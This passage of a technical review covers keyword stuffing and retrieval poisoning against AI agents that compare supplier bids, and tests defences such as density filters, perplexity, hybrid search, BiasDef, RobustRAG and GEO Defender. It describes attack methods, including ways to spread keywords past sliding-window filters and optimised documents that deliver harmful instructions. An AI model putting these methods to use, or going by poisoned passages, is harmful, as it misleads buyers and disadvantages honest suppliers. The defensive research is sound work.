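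The evidence that private collections are more vulnerable to spam is indirect. Chen and colleagues suggest that the open-source tools resisted spam well because they use outside search services that supply better sources. A company that connects similar software to its own folder loses those services' filtering. As a rough illustration, if retrieval had stopped none of the spam in their test and the other two stages had worked as before, the share getting through would have risen from 0.22% to about 12.5% (0.843 × 0.148). The real share could be quite different, because the few sites that got through retrieval in the test may have been unusual.

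The test that restricted the tools to a single domain comes closest to searching a private collection. The sites all promoted the same type of product and had no outside competition. Because they shared a domain, differences in domain reputation couldn't affect which ones were retrieved. Stuffing usually improved a site's chance of retrieval in this test. However, the researchers generated all the products from one pattern, so small differences in wording may have mattered more than they would between real bids.

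Private collections, such as a buyer's set of supplier bids, have some advantages over the open web. Strangers can't normally add documents, as they can on Medium or Zhihu. The buyer knows which company wrote each bid, and a bidder caught manipulating the process could lose the contract. The buyer can also measure coverage because it has a complete list of suppliers, whereas no one has a complete list of the web pages that might answer a question. These advantages affect the ranking only if the buyer designs the system to use them.

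### Has keyword stuffing changed a purchase?

None of these observations links a purchasing decision to keyword stuffing. Chen and colleagues measured which invented products the tools recommended, and Liu and colleagues measured citations and markers. Microsoft's report gives a hypothetical example in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider on an assistant's advice, but a planted memory leads the assistant to give that advice.

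The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because such cases would be hard to notice. The buyer gets a plausible recommendation, and the losing bidders don't see which passages the agent read. To investigate a complaint, the buyer would need to have kept the original documents, the agent's searches and the ranked chunks, and someone would have to run the wording test on them. If the recommendation changed, the buyer would still have to show that the people who signed the contract had relied on the original one.

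## Tests of defences

A buyer can defend a retrieval agent when documents enter the collection, when the search selects chunks, or when the agent compares options. Honest documents also repeat the buyer's words, so a useful test measures how a defence affects unaltered documents as well as how many altered ones it stops.

### Keyword density

Keyword density is the share of a text's words that are keywords. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues used the question's words as keywords and compared the keyword density of altered and unaltered documents. They cite a recommendation that a web page's density stay between 3% and 8%, and a spam filter that rejects pages above a fixed limit.

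Suppose the question is "What is your average delivery time for bearings?" and the keywords are "average", "delivery", "time" and "bearings". A 400-word brochure uses them 16 times, a density of 4%. Its supplier then adds a 20-word sentence that uses them ten more times. The density rises to 26/420, or 6.2%, which is still within the recommended range.

A sliding-window filter can catch the new sentence. It measures keyword density in 20 words at a time, moving along by five words, and records the highest value. The window covering the new sentence has a density of 10/20, or 50%. But the supplier could spread the ten extra keywords across the brochure, with at most three keywords in any 20 words. The overall density is then 26/410, or 6.3%, and no window exceeds 15%.

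A keyword-density check can also flag an honest page. For example, the FAQ entry "What is your average delivery time for bearings? Our average delivery time for bearings is nine days." has eight keywords in 17 words, so any 20-word window that contains it has a keyword density of at least 40%.

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of density in three sets of documents, one unaltered and two altered. The first altered set used the method from Zou and colleagues' *PoisonedRAG*, which here meant putting the question itself in front of a text that argued for one side of a controversial topic. The second contained the text that *FlippedRAG* adds, which comes from a model trained to imitate the target's retriever.

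| Documents | Whole document | Densest 20 words | Densest 50 words | Densest 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.4% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Question inserted | 18.4% | 52.9% | 24.4% | 18.4% |
| *FlippedRAG* text added | 6.4% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

Keyword density clearly separates the inserted questions from ordinary text, but *FlippedRAG*'s additions have close to normal density. The test also made the inserted questions easy to find because the texts were probably short. Their density is the same across the whole document as in a 100-word window, which suggests they were no longer than about 100 words. In a long brochure, one inserted question would barely change the density of the whole document, but measuring density in a short window would still detect it.

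They also tested a spam score based on how often a document uses each word and how rare the word is elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.2, it flagged 98.0% of the documents with inserted questions, 24.8% of the *FlippedRAG* documents and 7.2% of the unaltered ones. A threshold of 0.3 reduced false alarms to 0.3% but caught only 67.5% of the documents with inserted questions and 2.5% of the *FlippedRAG* documents.

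False alarms could be more common in a folder of bids, where every document uses the questionnaire's vocabulary. Tamber and Lin's classifiers also had trouble with ordinary passages. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested a related detector that looks for unusual vocabulary. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.40 out of 1 on Wikipedia articles and 0.01 on computer security posts. Words like "bypass" are unusual in an encyclopedia but not in security posts.

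### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is

perplexity = e^(−average of the natural logarithms of the words' probabilities)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Nonsense scores much higher because the model gives each next word a low probability. Perplexity filters are suited to catching the character strings that optimisation programs produce, which Jin and colleagues found easy to spot in product descriptions.

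A brochure that repeats keywords in ordinary sentences still reads as sensible text. In Chen and colleagues' test, the *FlippedRAG* documents had about the same perplexity as unaltered ones. The documents with inserted questions had unusually low perplexity, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a language model having written the rest of the text. Repetition may also lower perplexity, because a repeated phrase is easier to predict. A filter that flags only improbable text would miss all of these documents.

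A filter could reject unusually low values as well as high ones. Li and colleagues tested this in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* on web pages that optimisation methods had rewritten to attract citations. With the filter, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.3% to 50.0%.

The harm to honest suppliers depends on where the operator sets the perplexity limit. Thornton gives typical perplexities of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation, measured with GPT-2, an older language model. A limit of 45 would allow most marketing copy but exclude many specification sheets, which are more likely to contain the facts a buyer needs.

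Some attacks from 2026, including the one in *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), imitate ordinary text or document metadata, so a filter for odd-looking text may well miss them.

### Source records and access control

OWASP recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, restricting database access by user group, labelling the data, and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It also recommends text-extraction tools that detect hidden content. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks kept all ten categories, including the one that covers RAG.

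This advice comes without a test. In a tender, access control would stop bidders from editing each other's documents or submitting text under a false name, but not from stuffing keywords into their own bids, because every invited bidder is an authorised source.

Source records are still worth keeping, since several of the defences below depend on knowing which supplier wrote each chunk. An investigator could also use logs to see, for example, that one supplier filled most of the top-k for forty unrelated questions. A supplier with unusually good answers could produce the same pattern, so it justifies reading the documents but not rejecting the bid.

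### Hybrid search and reworded questions

Hybrid search is common for reasons unrelated to security, and Thornton tested whether it also works as a defence. He combined the two searches with the formula

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

after rescaling each kind of score to run from 0 to 1 for every question. A setting of α = 1 uses only embeddings.

Each attack used two documents that together delivered harmful instructions, such as how to disable a login check. An optimisation program had adjusted their wording to match the question's embedding. In a collection of 67,941 security posts, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks with embedding search alone, and in none with hybrid search, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The program had not added the question's exact words, so BM25 lowered the documents' ranking.

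Hybrid search can help a stuffed document that embedding search alone would have ranked second, because keyword stuffing adds the words that BM25 matches. In an invented example, an accurate chunk has an embedding score of 1.0 and a BM25 score of 0.5, while a stuffed chunk has scores of 0.8 and 1.0. The accurate chunk ranks first with embeddings alone. When the two scores are weighted equally (α = 0.5), it gets 0.75 and the stuffed chunk gets 0.90.

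Thornton's results on added keywords conflict. In one test, he added keywords to pairs of attack documents until the keywords made up between 1% and 15% of the text, and no pair reached the top five in any of the 25 configurations. In another, a program optimised the documents for embeddings and keyword overlap together, and both documents reached the top five in all 25 trials at every setting of α. The second test used only 2,000 documents, so the attack documents had much less competition. In the first test, some of the added keywords were general terms or random words, not words from the question.

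He counts the combined attack as successful only if the documents also stay out of the results for harmless questions, which gives success rates between 20% and 44%. A supplier has no reason to keep its bid out of the results for other questions, so the relevant figure for a buyer is the 25 out of 25. He recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but the combined attack did best at 0.3 and worst at 0.7, and 0.7 was enough to stop the embedding-only attacks. He didn't measure how α affects ordinary search quality.

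Chen and colleagues tested another defence, in which a language model restated each question without its original words before the search. Among the documents with inserted questions, the share of answers that moved towards the intended opinion fell from 56.7% to 43.3%. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether rewording protects against text written for a known question, but it is weak because the percentages fit counts of 17 and 13 out of 30, and a difference that small could easily be chance. For *FlippedRAG*'s own text, the share fell from 63.3% to 40.0%. They also tried hiding random words, which clearly reduced the attacks only when more than half of the words were hidden. They warn that the search may no longer rank honest documents properly when that many words are hidden.

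Liu and colleagues' defence also applies at this stage. It scores the words a document doesn't share with the question. This demoted stuffed documents but made search results much worse on ordinary collections.

### True passages that crowd out others

Filters for false or strange text can't help when every added passage is true and well written. Wu and Saxena (2025) tested this case in *Epistemic Bias Injection*. They say an answer has "epistemic bias" when it presents only one side of a question, even if each statement in it is correct.

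To measure bias, they needed a number for a passage's viewpoint. They took several passages with different views on the same question, computed their embeddings and found the direction in which the embeddings differed most. This is the first component of a standard technique called principal component analysis. A passage's polarization score is its position along that direction:

polarization score = u · d

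where u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and d is the passage's embedding. If u is (1, 0), a passage at (0.3, 0.9) scores 0.3 and one at (−0.3, 0.9) scores −0.3. The bias of an answer is the distance between its score and the score of the answer the system gives without an attack.

The scores agreed well with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly passages supported or opposed a position, with an average rank correlation of 0.896. Wu and Saxena didn't compare the scores with human ratings, and they say it is unknown how large a shift would change a reader's mind.

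Wu and Saxena's main test used 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, a language model wrote eight passages from different perspectives. Wu and Saxena picked the most extreme passage at each end of the scale, and the model wrote ten variations on each, with instructions to stay factual. They then added one, five or ten of these variations to the collection, all from the same side. The system searched with the embedding model TAS-B and passed five passages to a language model. Researchers had previously found attention heads in TAS-B that respond to repeated words.

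One added passage nearly always reached the top five. Five added passages took 92% to 93% of the places, and ten took 97% to 98%. Relevant Wikipedia passages fell from 64% of the places before the attack to 6% or 7% with five added passages and 1% or 2% with ten. In the supplier example's terms, the attacker's context share was above 90% with five or ten added passages.

Adding five passages also shifted the answers' polarization scores, by 125% of the usual distance from zero in one direction and 203% in the other. Answers from Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1 shifted by similar amounts when the models were given the same passages, even though the prompt included an instruction to think critically. Using a larger model or adding such an instruction is therefore a poor substitute for providing a balanced set of documents.

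Fact-checking didn't help either. Wu and Saxena ran each sentence through WikiCheck, an automated fact-checker. Among the sentences it could verify, it rated 73% to 79% as supported in the added passages but only 63% in the ordinary passages, so a filter that kept the best-supported text would have favoured the attacker.

A language model had written the added passages to answer the question directly, with arguments and evidence, so this was not keyword stuffing. But the passages crowd out others in the same way.

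### Limits on similar chunks

A simple defence is to limit how many chunks one supplier may contribute. In the supplier example, suppose the agent still reads five chunks but takes at most two from each supplier. When only C stuffs keywords, the agent reads C1, C2, A1, B1 and A2. These include C's and A's delivery rates but not B's, so decisive-fact recall rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and the agent can see that A beats C. When all three suppliers stuff keywords, none has more than two chunks in the top five even without the limit, so the limit changes nothing and decisive-fact recall stays at 1/3.

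The limit has to apply per supplier, not per file, or a bidder could get around it by splitting its brochure into ten documents. The limit can also hurt a supplier with a complicated product if the relevant facts are spread over three chunks.

None of the studies in this section tests such a limit, but Wu and Saxena tested a related method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It chooses chunks one at a time and subtracts points for resembling a chunk it has already chosen:

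score = λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a chosen chunk

With λ = 0.5, a second stuffed chunk with a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.90 to the first stuffed chunk scores −0.05. A rival's chunk with similarities of 0.64 and 0.50 scores 0.07, so the method selects it instead. This doesn't require information about who wrote the chunks.

MMR kept most of the added passages out, but it also excluded relevant ones. Even without an attack, the share of relevant passages in the top five fell from 64% to 34%, because two good passages on the same question often resemble each other. SMART, which also accounts for contradictions between passages, lowered the share by almost the same amount. Bids that answer the same questionnaire are also very similar, so MMR might drop the passage giving B's delivery rate because it resembles A's.

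### BiasDef

Wu and Saxena's own defence, BiasDef, uses the polarization score to remove suspicious passages. It works as follows:

1. The search fetches more candidates than the language model will read.
2. BiasDef finds the direction in which the candidates' embeddings differ most and gives each candidate a polarization score.
3. It tries different similarity thresholds and chooses one at which the scores above the line differ most from those below it. Passages above the line are suspects, since an attacker's passages should be both unusually relevant and unusually one-sided.
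4. It clears suspects whose scores resemble those of the other passages, and adds passages below the line whose embeddings are close to the remaining suspects.
5. It removes the suspects and fills the top-k with the most relevant passages left.

The difference in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Wu and Saxena prove that this divergence has a local maximum at the right threshold if every added passage is more relevant than every honest one and lies further to one side. Only about three quarters of the passages they generated had both properties, so they added step 4.

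The table shows the results with five added passages. Where there are two figures, they are for attacks in the two directions.

| Method | Added passages in top five | Relevant passages, no attack | Relevant passages, attack | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93%, 92% | 64% | 6%, 7% | 125%, 203% |
| MMR | 22%, 23% | 34% | 26%, 27% | 87%, 118% |
| SMART | 21%, 21% | 35% | 26%, 27% | 80%, 105% |
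| BiasDef | 19%, 19% | 56% | 48%, 48% | 28%, 12% |

BiasDef kept far more of the relevant passages than MMR or SMART and reduced the shift in the answers much more. Wu and Saxena report that it cut answer bias 6.2-fold compared with SMART, the best of the other defences, and 8.8-fold compared with no defence. These figures appear to be averages of six ratios, one for each combination of attack direction and number of added passages. In one case BiasDef's shift was close to zero, so the ratio to SMART is about 20, which raises the average. Dividing the average shifts instead gives reductions of about 3.8-fold compared with SMART and about 6.3-fold compared with no defence, which are still large.

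Without an attack, the defence reduced the share of relevant passages in the top five from 64% to 56% and made each question take about half a second longer.

BiasDef's failures seem to be concentrated in a minority of questions. It removed every added passage for over 70% of questions, yet when ten passages were added, they still made up 20% of the top five on average. If exactly 70% of questions had none, added passages must have taken about two thirds of the top-five places for the remaining questions. Passages that were less relevant or less extreme got past the filter more often. When Wu and Saxena added one passage, 86% to 93% of these got through, compared with 26% to 29% of the others.

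BiasDef may not work well for comparing suppliers. It assumes a main disagreement between two sides, but three bids don't form a scale from "for" to "against". The bids may differ most in product type or writing style. The filter also deletes the whole cluster it flags. If it correctly flagged C's four stuffed chunks, it would remove C's delivery rate along with the padding, and the buyer would lose one of the three options.

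### Searching separately for each supplier

A comparison needs evidence on every option, so the system can run a separate search for each supplier. In the supplier example, retrieving the top two chunks for each supplier restores all three delivery rates when only C stuffs keywords. The agent now reads six chunks (A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2), one more than before. The extra chunk doesn't explain the improvement, because a single search for six chunks would still have found only C's rate.

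When all three suppliers stuff their documents with keywords, searching each document separately finds only C's rate, because the passages with A's and B's rates (A2 and B2) rank last in their own documents. Separate searches guarantee that the agent gets text from every supplier, but not that the text includes the deciding fact.

With the separate searches, a supplier's chunks compete only with one another, so C can use stuffing to push out its own delivery rate but not A's. This is useful to C if its rate is poor.

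The agent should next search for the decisive attribute by name, such as "Supplier A: percentage of orders delivered on time", instead of asking which supplier is most reliable. A chunk with a table row labelled "orders delivered on time" is more likely to match this query. C could still repeat the phrase in several chunks of praise and leave the 88% in a footnote. If the search doesn't return a figure, the agent should report that it is missing and ask for it, because treating the gap as neutral would reward C for hiding the number.

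A separate search for each attribute of each supplier would mean 400 searches for forty suppliers and ten attributes. At two chunks per search, the agent would have 800 chunks to read. It would have to extract the facts one supplier at a time and compare them afterwards, which adds expense and gives it more chances to misread a figure.

A buyer who knows in advance which facts will decide the purchase can avoid the ranking by requiring suppliers to submit those facts as structured fields. For example, each supplier enters its on-time delivery rate in a form, and the agent reads the number from a table. Repeating "on-time delivery" in the brochure then doesn't affect whether the agent sees the rate.

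C now has to report its true rate of 88%, leave the field empty or lie, so the buyer should check the figure against an independent source, such as its own delivery records or past customers. The form must also define "on time". If C delivers 880 of 1,000 orders on the promised day and another 70 one day late, it could report 88% or 95% depending on the definition. Honest suppliers can't use the form to describe an advantage the buyer didn't think of. The buyer can still find those advantages with free-text search, provided that the results don't override the checked facts.

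All of this is design advice. The studies in this section don't test whether searches by supplier or attribute, or structured fields, protect against stuffing, and the figures for separate searches come from the invented supplier example.

### Answering from each document separately

Some defences keep the same top-k passages but change how the language model reads them. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the model one retrieved passage at a time, so that no passage can influence how it reads another. According to Chen and colleagues, who tested the method against their own attack, one version extracts keywords from the model's separate answers, counts them, and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones. Another version combines next-word probabilities across the passages, but Chen and colleagues found it too slow for practical use.

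Chen and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which RobustRAG kept the success rate of attacks on factual questions to about 5% or lower. It did much worse on controversial questions. The table shows the share of answers that moved towards the attacker's intended opinion, for attacks arguing for and against a position.

| Attack | No defence | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Question inserted before one-sided text | 56.7%, 66.7% | 36.7%, 33.3% |
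| *FlippedRAG* | 63.3%, 53.3% | 40.0%, 46.7% |
| Prompt injection | 26.7%, 50.0% | 16.7%, 13.3% |

A false answer to a factual question is usually a single name or number, which correct answers in other passages can outnumber. One-sided text contains many loaded words and phrases, so some of them remain after the count. These tests also appear to use 30 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

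Voting is also a poor fit for supplier comparison. When only C stuffs its bid, four of the five passages come from C, so C's words get the most votes. The more basic problem is that voting treats a fact as doubtful if only one passage mentions it, and most decisive facts in a set of bids appear only once. A's delivery rate, for example, appears in just one chunk even when nobody stuffs. Extracting the facts from each supplier's bid separately and then comparing them makes more sense.

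Several related defences mainly address planted answers, which a keyword-stuffed bid doesn't need. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) cites ReliabilityRAG, which shares researchers with RobustRAG, and SeCon-RAG, which filters texts in two stages. Zhang and colleagues propose HODOR, another defence that isolates documents. *GuardRAG* (2026) filters passages after retrieval, and its experiments use established poisoning attacks on question-answering benchmarks.

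### A defence against malicious GEO

Li and colleagues' GEO Defender (September 2026) targets pages that keep their original facts but are rewritten in a style that language models tend to cite. It combines a reranker trained to demote rewritten pages with written guidelines that the language model receives alongside the documents.

To train the reranker, they used groups of three documents for each question: an original page, a rewritten version of it, and another relevant page. They started with a small existing reranker and trained an add-on that moves both honest pages above the rewritten one. The add-on's correction for a document is

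correction = ln(new ranking share / old ranking share)

where the ranking shares of all the candidates add up to 1. If a page's share falls from 0.30 to 0.10, its correction is ln(1/3), or −1.10. A further term in the training keeps the corrections for the two honest pages close together, so that their order relative to each other changes little.

A language model wrote the guidelines by comparing cases where the defence had worked with cases where it had failed. The failures included relying on rewritten pages and ignoring useful honest ones. The guidelines therefore describe warning signs and the features of honest pages that resemble them.

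Li and colleagues gave each system ten web pages per question, one of them rewritten with one of seven GEO methods. The reranker chose five pages, and one of five recent language models wrote the answer. There were 36 training cases from three of the methods and 616 test cases from all seven.

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
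| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The last column compares the use of honest pages with their use when no page had been rewritten, to show whether a defence makes the model warier of sources in general. This was the fixed warning's main effect on GPT-5.5. Use of the rewritten page fell from 45.5% to 36.4%, but use of honest pages also fell, from 89.7% to 71.7%.

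With GPT-5.5, the new reranker alone reduced use of the rewritten page to 10.1%, with use of honest pages at 98.8%. The guidelines alone achieved a similar 10.4%, but use of honest pages fell to 78.0%. The reranker therefore provided most of the benefit with little loss in the use of honest pages. The complete defence also worked on the four GEO methods left out of its training, though less evenly on two of them.

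These results are strong for a search engine that has nine other pages to cite, but they would worry a buyer with three bids. The rewritten page keeps its original facts, so a rate of 6.2% means those facts have almost disappeared from the answers. The measure of honest pages doesn't count this as a loss. The reranker could also demote a supplier that merely hired a good technical writer. An objective comparison would remove the advantage of the wording but still count the supplier's delivery rate.

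The test had only one rewritten page per question, so it doesn't show what happens when most bids are optimised. One of the seven methods is Aggarwal and colleagues' original GEO, which includes keyword stuffing among its nine techniques, but the main results don't include a separate figure for keyword stuffing.

### Which defences were tested on stuffed text?

Two defences from earlier sections were tested against the attacks closest to plain stuffing. The others were tested against attacks that combined the question's words with other content, or against a different kind of attack.

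| Defence | Altered text in the test | Evidence on plain stuffing |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the words not shared with the question | On-topic documents that repeat the question's words without answering it | Direct, but only eight constructed themes |
| Tamber and Lin's classifiers | Keywords or questions in random and scrambled passages | Direct, but the surrounding text is off topic |
| Keyword density and spam scores | The question before a one-sided text | Close |
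| Rewording the question | The question before a one-sided text | Close, but a small sample |
| Perplexity filters | The same texts, and GEO rewrites | Partial |
| RobustRAG | The same texts, false answers and instructions | Partial |
| Hybrid search | Pairs of harmful documents, some with added keywords | Partial and conflicting |
| MMR, SMART and BiasDef | True but one-sided passages | None |
| GEO Defender | Pages rewritten to attract citations | No separate result |
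| Source records and access control | None | Design advice |
| Limits per supplier, separate searches and structured fields | None in these studies | Design advice |

A buyer can check the untested designs by running the wording test on old bids and counting how many decisive facts reach the agent under each design. The buyer can also run the unaltered bids through the same system to see how much the defence disadvantages honest suppliers.
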